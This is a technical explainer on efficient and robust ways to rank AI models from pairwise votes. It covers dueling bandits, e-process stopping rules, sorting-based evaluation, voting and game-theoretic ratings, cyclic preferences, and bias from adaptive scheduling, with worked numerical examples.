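### Finding the best model without ranking the rest

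Many leaderboard readers only want to know the top model. Researchers call the task of finding it "dueling bandits". A program repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one won. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) also covers methods that rank all the options, including Maystre and Grossglauser's.

Finding the best model usually takes fewer comparisons than ranking them all, because the order of the losers doesn't matter. Falahatgar and colleagues use a knockout that drops half the models in each round and compares the remaining ones more carefully as their number falls. For n models, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to n, while a full ranking takes at least log n times as many.

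*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) studies how to find a Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other model in more than half of their battles. A program can confirm the winner by showing that it beats each rival, or by showing that every rival loses to some model. Suppose B beats A only 51% of the time, which takes thousands of battles to confirm, but C beats A 70% of the time. A few dozen battles between A and C would rule A out. But the program must first discover that C is the opponent to use, and Saad and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this trade-off between searching and confirming. The shortcut doesn't help with a full ranking, which must still place A relative to B. It also doesn't arise under Bradley-Terry, where the best model is always every rival's hardest opponent.

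Which model is best also depends on how "best" is defined. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) gives the example of an option that beats each of the others 51% of the time, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Another option loses to it 49% to 51% but always beats the rest, so its average win rate is far higher. A Condorcet winner may not exist, although some option always has the highest average win rate. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) avoids this problem by defining the best option as the one that beats the most others.

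A developer may have an even narrower question, such as whether its new model belongs in the top five. Kuang and Xia (2026) study this in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, using ordinary benchmarks that score each model on each question. If the fifth and sixth models are almost tied, identifying the whole top five takes an extremely large number of model responses, but checking a model that is clearly above or below the cut-off does not. In pools of 15 models, their method answered the narrower question with 46% to 68% fewer responses than an earlier method that stops testing models once their place is clear.

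### The e-process as a bet

A sorting program needs a rule for ending each comparison. An ordinary 5% significance test is valid only if the organisers fix the number of votes in advance. If they check it after every vote and stop at the first significant result, they will declare a winner between equal models far more often than 5% of the time.

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that lets organisers check the results after every battle and stop at any time without exceeding the promised error rate, a property called anytime validity. It works like a gambler's account that opens with 1 unit. Before each vote, the gambler stakes part of the account, at even odds, on model A. If A is no better than B, the game is fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the account ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. For a permitted error rate α, the rule is to declare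 A the winner once the account reaches 1/α.

In this invented run, α is 5%, so the threshold is 20. At every vote, one account bets 60% of its capital on A, and a second account bets 60% of its capital on B. A correct bet multiplies the account's capital by 1.6, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.4.

| Vote | Winner | Account backing A | Account backing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.60 | 0.400 |
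| 2 | A | 2.56 | 0.160 |
| 3 | A | 4.10 | 0.064 |
| 4 | B | 1.64 | 0.102 |
| 5 | A | 2.62 | 0.041 |
| 6 | A | 4.19 | 0.016 |
| 7 | A | 6.71 | 0.007 |
| 8 | A | 10.74 | 0.003 |
| 9 | A | 17.18 | 0.001 |
| 10 | A | 27.49 | 0.0004 |

The comparison ends at the tenth vote with A as the winner. If the models were equal, each vote would be equally likely to multiply either account by 1.6 or by 0.4, so the average multiplier would be 1.

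The size of the stake affects the test's speed but not its validity. If A wins 80% of votes, the ideal stake is 60%, and the account takes about 16 votes to reach 20. If A wins only 60% of votes, the ideal stake is 20%, and the account takes about 150 votes. A 60% stake would then lose about 8% of the capital per vote on average. If A leads by 10 Elo points, the account takes about 7,200 votes even with the ideal stake for that lead.

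### How the Google Research algorithm works

In November 2026, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues at Google Research combined these ideas. Quicksort or merge sort chooses which pair to compare. For each pair, their program runs two e-processes, one betting on each model, and reports as the winner the model whose e-process reaches the threshold first. The program sets its stake from the win rate in the pair's earlier votes, so it bets more when one model is clearly ahead.

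The program also chooses the prompts, favouring those on which voters are likely to prefer the model it is backing, because these should make the account grow faster. At first it gives equal weight to prompts that favour either model, then shifts towards prompts that favour the model with the larger account. The predictions come from a language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, which reads ten earlier prompts with their winners, picks ten promising new prompts and estimates each model's chance of winning on them.

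Choosing favourable prompts would distort the result, so the program corrects for it after each vote by multiplying both accounts by p/q, where p is the prompt's share of the prompt distribution and q is the probability with which the program draws it. Suppose half the prompts are about coding, where voters prefer A 90% of the time, and half ask for letters, where they prefer A 60% of the time. A's overall win rate is then 75%. With the best stake for that rate, the program would raise the share of coding prompts to 58%, then multiply the accounts by 0.86 after each coding vote and by 1.20 after each letter vote. Bad predictions slow the comparison down but don't raise its error rate.

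In this example, choosing prompts would cut the expected number of votes only from about 23 to 21, even with perfect predictions.

The last component divides the permitted error among the pairs. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues allow more error on pairs that would take many votes to settle, and on near-ties, where a wrong answer does little harm. They use 20 pilot votes per pair to estimate which pairs these are, and they include those votes in the total number of votes.

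If the permitted chances of error for all pairs add up to 5%, the final order has at least a 95% chance of matching the one the same sorting algorithm would produce with perfect answers. The experiments used looser limits. The simpler versions allowed a 5% chance of error on each comparison, and merge sort on 46 models can take 213 comparisons, so that limit allows about ten wrong answers. Limiting the chance of error for the whole order to 5% would require raising the evidence threshold for each comparison from 20 to about 4,300, which would take roughly 2.8 times as many votes. The adaptive version allowed up to a 99% chance of error on a single pair. At that level the threshold is only 1.01, so almost any evidence ends the comparison.

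### Results on three datasets

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues replayed stored votes from a public Arena dataset, a smaller multilingual Arena dataset called PPE, and UltraFeedback, which has 63,000 comparisons. To measure how well each ranking agreed with the votes, they calculated the share of votes won by the higher-ranked model in each pair and averaged these shares over all pairs. A random order scores 50%. The ceiling is the score from choosing the majority winner in every pair, which no single order can reach when the majority preferences form cycles.

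Each cell gives the agreement, with the share of stored votes used in brackets.

| Method | Arena, 46 models | PPE, 19 models | UltraFeedback, 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksort, adaptive error | 61.0% (9.7%) | 59.3% (21.8%) | 74.7% (6.8%) |
| Merge sort, adaptive error | 60.1% (9.7%) | 58.3% (21.7%) | 74.5% (7.6%) |
| Quicksort, 5% error per comparison | 61.9% (15.0%) | 58.4% (29.7%) | 74.9% (11.5%) |
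| Heckel and colleagues' active ranking | 59.8% (72.9%) | 57.4% (51.8%) | 65.4% (64.8%) |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 62.6% (100%) | 59.8% (100%) | 75.0% (100%) |
| Ceiling | 63.7% | 60.8% | 75.2% |

On Arena data, quicksort with adaptive error scored 1.6 points below the Bradley-Terry ranking while using less than a tenth of the votes. The gap looks small partly because a random order already scores 50%. Quicksort improved on a random order by 11.0 points and Bradley-Terry by 12.6, so sorting gave up about an eighth of the improvement possible with the full data.

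Much of the saving in votes comes from skipping pairs. If every comparison gave the correct answer, quicksort on 46 models would compare about 231 of the 1,035 pairs on average. With the same number of votes per pair, skipping the others would save 78% of the votes. The rest of the saving comes from stopping early and allowing more error on difficult pairs.

Heckel and colleagues' method did badly on all three datasets, and its wide intervals probably explain much of this. The 46 Arena models had roughly 4,100 stored battles each. Even with the smaller constants, the method could separate two models after that many battles only if their average win rates differed by more than 4 percentage points. If the models' win rates were evenly spread between 25% and 75%, neighbours would be only about 1 point apart.

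Choosing prompts had a small effect by itself. In separate tests on single pairs, the language model's choices needed fewer votes than random prompts in 57.3% of trials on Arena, 56.8% on PPE and 59.3% on UltraFeedback. The Arena figure has a margin of error of 7.0 points, about the size of its advantage over 50%. Inside quicksort with a 5% error per comparison, choosing prompts reduced the Arena votes only from 15.6% to 15.0%, which is within the margin of error.

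With adaptive error, the reduction was larger, from 13.4% to 9.7% on Arena and from 11.9% to 6.8% on UltraFeedback. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that informative first prompts matter more when a comparison needs only a few votes. The extra cost was only about two cents in language model fees for each Arena vote saved.

The tests don't compare quicksort with ratings fitted to an equally small number of random battles, the kind of baseline that did well for Lanctot and colleagues. Quicksort used about 9,100 Arena votes. With the same number of votes, random pairing would have given each model about 400 battles, enough for a standard error of roughly 17 Elo points. Without this comparison, the results show that a tenth of the votes can produce a good ranking, but not that sorting is the best way to use them.

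### What a replay of stored votes can't show

The replay probably understates how many votes close comparisons need. On average, each Arena pair had only about 90 stored votes. At a 5% error rate, a pair in which one model wins 60% of the time needs about 150 votes, which means many comparisons would have run out of data before either account reached 20. On a live site, they would have continued and used more votes.

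The stored votes are also an imperfect standard for checking rankings. PPE has about 78 votes per pair, and among its top ten models, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues could not distinguish the votes for 23 of the 45 pairs from an even split. The merge sort ranking disagreed with the majority vote on ten pairs, nine of which were among those 23. These disagreements may not be mistakes, but finding out would take more stored votes.

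Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues needed votes for any pair the sort might choose, so they kept only the largest group of models they could find in which every pair had already been compared. This excludes many of the new and rarely tested models that a live schedule would have to handle.

The program also chose from prompts that people had already written and judged for the same two models. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, so its organisers couldn't choose them this way without changing how the site works. The method suits a company that has a fixed list of prompts and pays its judges.

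Live voting also raises a timing problem, because thousands of visitors may vote at once, while a sorting algorithm often needs one result before it can choose the next pair. Quicksort can compare all the models in a group with the pivot at the same time, but a single merge in merge sort has to proceed one comparison at a time.

### Adding a model to a sorted list

The program can add a new model to the sorted list with a binary search, like Inclusion Arena's placement matches, instead of sorting the whole list again. This takes about nine comparisons in a list of 427 models.

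The last comparisons usually need far more votes than the early ones. If the newcomer is 100 Elo points from the middle model, an e-process with a 5% error needs about 75 votes to tell them apart. If the newcomer is 10 points from its eventual neighbour, that comparison needs about 7,200 votes, more than the 4,273 that Arena's leader had received in total by mid-November. The organisers can limit the votes per comparison, as Falahatgar and colleagues do, and accept an uncertain order among close neighbours.

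An early mistake in the search is more serious than one on Inclusion Arena, where later battles can correct it. Falahatgar and colleagues reduce this risk with a search that can backtrack and try the other half when later results don't fit. On a rated leaderboard, the newcomer's battles also improve its opponents' rating estimates, while in a sorted list they only determine the newcomer's position.

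## The case for treating results as votes or as a game

Sorting algorithms and Bradley-Terry fits both return an order even when the results contain a cycle. Some researchers therefore treat each battle as a vote and borrow rules from elections, where majorities can also form cycles. Others treat the results as payoffs in a game. Both groups argue that giving each model a single strength score is misleading when there are cycles or when the pool contains near-copies of one model. Several of their rules have proven limits on how much cycles or near-copies can distort the ranking.

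### How a fit can miss the model that beats all the others

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, give an example with five voters. Two voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, and the other three rank them C, A, B. If each voter judges every pair once, the wins are:

| | over A | over B | over C | Total wins | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
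| A | – | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1269 |
| B | 0 | – | 2 | 2 | 1000 |
| C | 3 | 3 | – | 6 | 1216 |

C is the Condorcet winner, because it beats each of the others 3 to 2. The Bradley-Terry fit still puts A first by 53 points, since A beat B 5 to 0 and the order follows total wins. The fit predicts that A will beat C 58% of the time, but A won only 40% of their battles.

A does belong first by average win rate, but supporters of voting rules object that most voters prefer C to A. Their objection is strongest when voters disagree systematically, as the two groups here do. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that Arena's formula doesn't account for who is voting, so a single score hides such groups.

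The same reversal can happen when all voters want the same thing but some differences are hard to see. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes three answers, of which A is the best and C the worst. C's faults are obvious, while A's advantages take careful reading. In one version, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. B's average win rate is then 64% and A's is 60%, so the fit puts B first, and more votes of the same kind would only make this wrong order more certain.

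### How copies reorder other models

In this invented pool, every pair meets equally often. The organisers then add exact copies of C, each of which wins half its battles against C.

| | Win rate over A | over B | over C | Average, one C | Average, two Cs | Average, three Cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 55% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 56.3% |
| B | 40% | – | 70% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 62.5% |
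| C | 45% | 30% | – | 37.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% |

A leads the original pool, but adding one copy of C puts B ahead, because B does better against C than A does. Neither A nor B has changed, and A still beats B 60% of the time. Developers can add such copies to a leaderboard without intending to manipulate the ranking, for example when one developer releases small updates or when several companies adapt the same open-weight model.

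Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, call a rating method clone-invariant if a copy of a player always receives the same rating as the original and leaves all other ratings unchanged. They use a variant of rock-paper-scissors to show that average payoffs lack this property. When most players in the pool play close to paper, average payoffs favour scissors, but a different mix would favour rock or paper.

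Clone invariance holds when win rates are exact. With a limited number of votes, identical copies of a model get different scores by chance, so a developer that enters several copies has several chances at a high score. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) finds, in simulations calibrated to Arena data, that some models could rise many places in the ranking this way.

### Copeland, Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries

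We can compare three voting rules on an invented set of results that contains a cycle. Each pair of systems has played 100 battles. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three beat D.

| | over A | over B | over C | over D | Average win rate | Copeland score | Ranked Pairs | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 45 | 80 | 61.7% | 2 | 1st | 57% |
| B | 40 | – | 70 | 95 | 68.3% | 2 | 2nd | 14% |
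| C | 55 | 30 | – | 75 | 53.3% | 2 | 3rd | 29% |
| D | 20 | 5 | 25 | – | 16.7% | 0 | 4th | 0% |

A Bradley-Terry fit would put B first, largely because B beat the weakest model by the widest margin.

Copeland's rule ignores margins of victory. A model scores one point for each opponent it beats in most of their battles and half a point for each opponent it ties with. A Condorcet winner always comes first, since it is the only model that can score every point. In a cycle the rule often leaves a tie, as it does here. Adding a copy of a model can also change the ranking. With a second C in the pool, B would have 3 points, each C would have 2.5 and A would have 2.

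Ranked Pairs uses the margins to break cycles. The organisers list the pairwise results from the largest margin to the smallest and accept each in turn, unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here they accept B over D, A over D, C over D, B over C and A over B. They reject C over A, the narrowest result, and the accepted results give the order A, B, C, D. The rule puts a Condorcet winner first, and adding copies of a model can't change the winner, except that a copy may win in place of its original.

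A maximal lottery gives each model a probability of being chosen as the winner. It is calculated from a game in which two players each pick a model in secret, and the winner receives the margin between the two models. The lottery is each player's strategy in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the example, both players pick A with probability 4/7, B with 1/7 and C with 2/7. Against this mixture, A, B and C break even on average, and D loses. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 100%. Copies of a model share its probability and don't change the other models' probabilities. To get a full ranking, the organisers can set aside the models with a positive probability and repeat the calculation on the rest.

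### Nash averaging

Nash averaging applies the same idea to models and tasks. One player picks a model and receives its score, and the other picks a task and tries to keep that score low. At equilibrium, the task player uses a mixture of tasks, and each model's rating is its expected score on that mixture. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its choices most evenly. Marris and colleagues describe the result as clone-invariant, meaning that adding copies of tasks a model does well on doesn't raise its rating.

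The weakness is that the task player looks for tasks on which every model does badly. Suppose model X scores 90 on coding and 40 on riddles, while model Y scores 50 on coding and 45 on riddles. The task player always picks riddles, so Y gets a rating of 45 and X gets 40. Most people would prefer X, which averages 65 across the two tasks, compared with 47.5 for Y.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

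The Kemeny-Young voting rule defines the best ranking as the one that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. In the example with five voters, the order C, A, B contradicts 4 of the 15 votes, while the Bradley-Terry order A, C, B contradicts 5. Calculating the Kemeny-Young ranking becomes impractical for large pools of systems.

Lanctot and colleagues designed Soft Condorcet Optimization to approximate it. The method gives each model a rating θ within a fixed range. For every vote that prefers model a to model b, it adds a penalty of

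1 / (1 + e^((θ(a) − θ(b))/τ)),

where τ sets how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty is close to 0 if a's rating is well above b's and close to 1 if it is well below. A computer then adjusts the ratings to make the total as small as possible. The Bradley-Terry fit also penalises votes that go against the ratings, but its penalty grows without limit as the gap widens, so upsets against a much stronger model pull hard on the result.

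Lanctot and colleagues prove that at the lowest possible total, a Condorcet winner has the highest rating the range allows. In practice, the computer may settle on ratings whose total is lower than that of similar ratings but not the lowest possible. On 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, an archive of elections and other preference data, the method put a Condorcet winner first, when one existed, in 92% to 100% of cases in each size group up to 500 alternatives. Above that size, it did so in only 56%.

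Soft Condorcet Optimization works well even when many pairs have never met. In simulations with 20 players and four-player games, it came closest to the true order whenever at least 59% of pairs had never met. Elo did about as well when the games were random, but worse when the schedule matched players of similar skill, as Inclusion Arena does. A larger test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, among 52,958 people. On games held back for testing, Soft Condorcet Optimization misordered about 8.1 of the 21 pairs of players per game, compared with 8.3 for both Elo and Copeland. Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries were too slow to run on a pool of that size.

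### Rankings of language models that resist copies

Voting rules can protect a ranking against copied models, but copied prompts still change the result because each prompt acts as a vote and voting rules are meant to count repeated votes. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) aims to protect against both kinds of copying with a three-player game. A "king" and a "rebel" each choose a model, and a "prompt player" chooses the prompt. The king gains when its model gives the better answer, and the rebel gains when the king loses. The prompt player gains when the two answers differ clearly in quality, so it has no reason to choose a prompt on which all models fail equally. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain or lose by switching to it at equilibrium.

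Games with three players can have many equilibria, and a common way to choose one is to favour the one that spreads probability most evenly over the options. Adding copies of an option distorts that choice. If a player has options A and B and somebody adds nine copies of B, an even spread puts 10/11 of the probability on B and its copies instead of half. Liu and colleagues replaced the usual measure of evenness with one that counts identical options as a single option.

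Liu and colleagues tested the method on 17 models and the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark chosen to separate strong models. A judge model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave eight verdicts on every pair of models for every prompt, 544,000 in total. Before any prompts were added, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models one or two places apart. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the leader, did badly. With 250 added, it had dropped well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. The method's guarantee covers only exact copies, though near-copies also had a limited effect on the equilibrium ranking. Because Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the judge and the leader, the test is good evidence about how copies affect the rankings but poor evidence about which model was best.

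Marris and colleagues' deviation ratings avoid the need to choose an equilibrium. They use a looser kind of equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate their choices. The method finds an arrangement that minimizes the most any player could gain by switching to another option, fixes the ratings this determines, and repeats the process for the remaining options. The ratings are unique even when several arrangements produce them. On the 18 tasks of the LiveBench benchmark, using data from August 2024, four models with strengths on different tasks tied for first place: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

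A four-way tie may fairly describe models with different strengths, but it doesn't help a buyer who has to pick one. These ratings also depend heavily on the few prompts that separate the leading models, and they ignore repetition, so a type of request that makes up half of all real use can count for less than a rare one.

### The active evaluation benchmark

*Active Evaluation of General Agents*, the 2026 benchmark by Lanctot and colleagues, compares 17 algorithms from these traditions and from simpler ones. In every round, an algorithm chooses a task and two AI agents, receives both scores and updates its ranking. In the synthetic test, each of 50 tasks has its own ranking of 8 agents, which varies around a true overall ranking. The other test uses recorded scores from 8 players, most of them AI systems, on 57 Atari games.

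The table gives the share of pairs in the wrong order, averaged over 10,000 rounds. For the middle column, the team added eight near-copies of randomly chosen agents but checked only the order of the original eight.

| Method | Synthetic tasks | Synthetic tasks with near-copies | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 0.3% | 26.0% |
| Elo fit | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
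| Copeland | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Ranked Pairs | 1.2% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Maximal lotteries | 1.3% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Nash averaging | 8.8% | 11.6% | 10.6% |

Elo was reliable throughout, while the plain average was best on synthetic tasks and worst on Atari. Nash averaging did badly because it concentrates on tasks where agents score poorly, and the order on those tasks can be far from the overall order. On 15 of the 57 Atari games, at least 8 of the 28 pairs of agents are ordered differently than in the overall ranking. The Atari figure for Nash averaging comes from a version that updates after every result. That version put only 1.0% of pairs in the wrong order in the test with near-copies, so its results depend heavily on the tasks.

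Soft Condorcet Optimization did best on Atari, with an error about a quarter lower than Elo's on the full order and 42% lower on a measure that focuses on the top three. Atari has no known true order, however, so the team measured error against the order that agrees best with the 57 separate game rankings. This suits Soft Condorcet Optimization, which is built to find an order very close to that one.

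The test with near-copies also damages Elo less than the invented pool above, where the organisers copied the one model that B beat most easily. The test's random copies favour no particular agent, so their effects partly cancel. Even so, Ranked Pairs is proven to resist copies but made almost three times as many errors as Elo, which suggests that sampling noise can matter more than the guarantee when data is limited.

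Twelve of the 17 algorithms chose their pairs of agents at random, so the benchmark mainly compares ways of combining results and gives little evidence about which schedule is best.

### How cyclic are real results?

The case for replacing the Bradley-Terry model depends largely on how far real results depart from it. Under the model, the log-odds around any loop of pairings sum to zero. If A leads B by 0.3 and B leads C by 0.2, then A must lead C by 0.5. Xing used this property to split Chatbot Arena results into a part that one score per AI model can explain and a cyclic remainder. The analysis covered 32 AI models and 15,001 votes, excluding ties, on pairs with at least 100 votes each.

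The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. Votes drawn at random from a Bradley-Terry model would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty, so the departure from the model is probably real. It was largest for coding prompts. It may come from mixing different prompts and voters, which can create cycles even if each voter is consistent. There can also be a cyclic part without an actual cycle. In Xing's example with the three answers, A beats B and C, and B beats C, but the log-odds around the loop don't add up to zero.

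In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) likewise rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight datasets they tested, including chess, tennis and 129 models from Chatbot Arena. They then compared Elo's predictions with two methods that allow cycles, one that gives each competitor several numbers and one that tracks every pair's win rate separately. The table shows the average prediction error, where lower is better and guessing 50% every time would score 0.693.

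| Dataset | Elo | Several numbers per competitor | Separate win rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

Elo predicted Chatbot Arena's votes slightly better than the richer methods did, but it did worse than they did on Hearthstone, an online card game. Tang and colleagues explain that richer methods need more data because they have more numbers to estimate. Hearthstone also has much stronger cycles than chat votes do, which is a more likely reason for the contrast than a lack of data, since both datasets have about 180 battles per pair on average.

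Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles among the models over 31,472 games in Game Arena's contest in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and Copeland, Ranked Pairs and Elo all gave the same order. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues replayed Arena votes, choosing the majority winner in every pair beat the Bradley-Terry order by only about one percentage point.

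Judge models produce cycles on individual prompts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested several groups of three models and found inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 8% of prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and on 21% to 23% with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. These inconsistencies mostly cancelled out in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on 20 models, which contained no cycle when averaged over all prompts and both answer orders. The win rates were still uneven enough that, when every model was compared only with a single baseline, the ranking changed with the choice of baseline. A round robin with a Bradley-Terry fit raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%.

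One scale therefore fits chat votes nearly as well as anything more complicated. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that the Bradley-Terry fit loses 0.0013 bits of information per vote, which by Xing's approximation corresponds to a typical error of about 15 Elo points in the gap between two models. An error of that size hardly affects predictions, since it changes an even match to about 52%. But it is several times the 2-point gap between Arena's two leaders in September 2026, so the choice of ranking rule could decide which of them comes first.

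Organisers would need far more battles per pair than they usually collect to settle whether the leading models form a cycle. A win rate of 52% is two standard errors from an even split only after 2,500 battles, so checking all 45 pairs among ten models would take about 112,500. The mix of prompts and voters should stay the same for every pair, because differences in the mix could create false cycles. Any cycle found this way needs a second test on new votes, because ten models form 120 groups of three, and some will look cyclic by chance. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory (2026)* presents a method for estimating the cyclic part and the ordinary strengths together from such data.

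### What the rules need from a schedule

Most of these rules take a complete table of results as their input, which sparse schedules don't provide.

| Rule | Results needed | Problem with an uneven schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | The winner of every pair | A missing pair has no winner to count |
| Ranked Pairs, maximal lotteries | The margin for every pair | Margins in votes grow with the number of battles |
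| Nash averaging | Every model's score on every task | Missing scores leave gaps in the payoffs |
| Liu and colleagues' ratings | Every pair's result on every prompt | Missing results leave gaps in the payoffs |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | Enough battles to connect all the models | Pairs that meet often have more influence |

Copeland is the easiest complete-table rule to collect data for, because it uses only the winner of each pair. A scheduler can stop comparing a lopsided pair after a few battles, so one like Game Arena's, which gives every available pair at least some battles, suits Copeland well. Pairing systems of similar strength, or sorting them, leaves too many pairs without any result.

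Ranked Pairs needs more care when some pairs have played more battles than others. A pair that splits 1,000 battles 520 to 480 has a margin of 40 votes. A pair that splits 50 battles 40 to 10 has a margin of only 30, although its result is far more one-sided. The rule would accept the first result before the second because the schedule gave that pair more battles. Organisers can use win rates instead of vote counts, but then a pair with very few battles may show a large margin by luck.

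Game-theoretic ratings of language models need the data that is hardest to collect. Only two models answer each prompt on Arena, so Marris and colleagues could not use its data and used LiveBench instead. A company with a fixed list of prompts could have every model answer all of them and have a judge model compare the answers. With as many verdicts per pair of models as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, this would take about 364 million verdicts for the 427 models on Arena's text board, but only 180,000 for the top ten.

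## Does a schedule that reacts to results bias the ranking?

Adaptive schedules need fewer battles because they concentrate on pairs whose order is unclear. This raises three problems, and fixing one may not fix the others. If the Bradley-Terry formula is only approximately right, the fitted order depends on which pairs were compared. If past results decide the next battle, the estimates can be biased even when every vote is honest. And if people check a leaderboard every day, they will see false claims more often than they would expect from its 95% intervals.

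### The fitted order depends on who met whom

Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score. If the organisers schedule only A–B and B–C, the fit puts A about 70 Elo points above B and B about 70 above C, because a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of that size. This puts A about 141 points above C, so the fit predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, although A wins only 40% of their battles.

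Adding some A–C battles reduces the error gradually:

| A–C battles for every 1,000 in each other pair | A's fitted lead over C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 141 points |
| 100 | 105 |
| 500 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −28 |

More battles on the same schedule don't reduce the bias. With 1,000 battles each for A–B and B–C, the 95% interval for A's lead over C runs from about 110 to 172 points. With 100,000 each, it would be ten times narrower but still centred on 141. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove more generally in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that without transitivity, Elo ratings depend on who plays whom.

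The problem can arise without a cycle. In this invented pool, A does at least as well as B against every opponent and also beats B directly:

| | over A | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 60% | 90% |
| B | 45% | – | 60% | 90% |
| C | 40% | 40% | – | 60% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 40% | – |

Suppose A plays only C, B plays only D, and C and D also play each other. The fit puts B 382 points above D but A only 141 points above D, so B leads A by 241 points. Tang and colleagues show that such reversals can persist with unlimited data, and that looking only at players with clearly separated scores doesn't always avoid them. They prove that under uniform play, the fit recovers the true order if a better player does at least as well as a worse one against everybody. Without that condition, the fit can give the wrong order even under uniform play, as in the earlier example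 with five voters.

Under a uniform schedule, the ranking therefore still depends on the opponents, but everyone can see the weights because each pair counts equally.

How much this matters depends on how badly the formula fits. Xing estimates that rating gaps in Chatbot Arena are typically off by about 15 points, which suggests that the schedule could reorder close neighbours but not models 100 points apart. The effect seems to have been much larger in HumorRank, where HumorGen-7B lost 143 points when Ajayi and Mitra cut the schedule to two Swiss rounds. In Game Arena's chess replay, the scheduler usually put the runner-up first. Random error alone would have slightly favoured the actual leader, so the scheduler probably shifted the gap between the two in a consistent direction.

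### How luck gets frozen into the estimates

Choosing battles by past results causes trouble even if there are only two models. Suppose a newcomer is exactly as good as its opponent and they play two battles. If the newcomer loses both, the organisers stop. Otherwise they schedule two more. The newcomer loses both opening battles a quarter of the time and finishes with a win rate of 0%. Half the time it wins one of the two and averages 50% after four battles, and a quarter of the time it wins both and averages 75%. Its expected win rate is

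¼ × 0% + ½ × 50% + ¼ × 75% = 43.75%.

The estimate is too low on average, even though every vote was fair. Unlucky results ended the series before more battles could offset them, while lucky results let it continue and further battles diluted them.

This bias fades as battles accumulate if the Bradley-Terry formula is right and every model keeps playing. The scheduler uses only results already in the record, so its choices don't change which strengths best explain that record. But Fang and colleagues note that statistical analyses of Bradley-Terry often assume that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the models' strengths, an assumption that an adaptive schedule violates by design.

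Education researchers have already debated this question for adaptive comparison of essays. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* recounts how Tom Bramley's simulations convinced him that adaptivity had inflated the method's reported reliability, and how the method's developers responded with a modified algorithm. Reliability here means the share of the spread in scores that reflects real differences in quality. If two equally good essays get different scores early on by chance, an adaptive schedule pairs them with different opponents and may never compare them with each other. The false gap then remains in the scores, and the reliability formula counts it as a real difference.

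*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* warns that adaptive and Swiss schedules can greatly increase the bias in estimated strengths, and that existing corrections don't remove it. Because of such concerns, the assessment company Digital Assess made its scheduling less adaptive, and the largest platform, No More Marking, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. An essay usually gets a few dozen judgements at most, while an established AI model gets thousands of votes, so on an AI leaderboard this bias should mainly affect new models.

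### Weighting each vote by its chance of selection

The standard correction is to divide each vote by the probability that the schedule would select that pair, and Chiang and colleagues built this into Chatbot Arena's 2024 design. Instead of stopping after two losses, the organisers in the newcomer example could give the pair a 10% chance of each further battle and count each of those votes ten times. If they then divide the weighted wins by the four planned battles, the expected win rate returns to 50%.

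The same weights correct a Bradley-Terry fit. Suppose the cycle described earlier has 1,000 battles each for A–B and B–C but only 100 for A–C. The unweighted fit puts A 105 points above C. In the weighted fit, each A–C vote counts ten times as much as a vote on another pair, and the three models tie, apart from random error.

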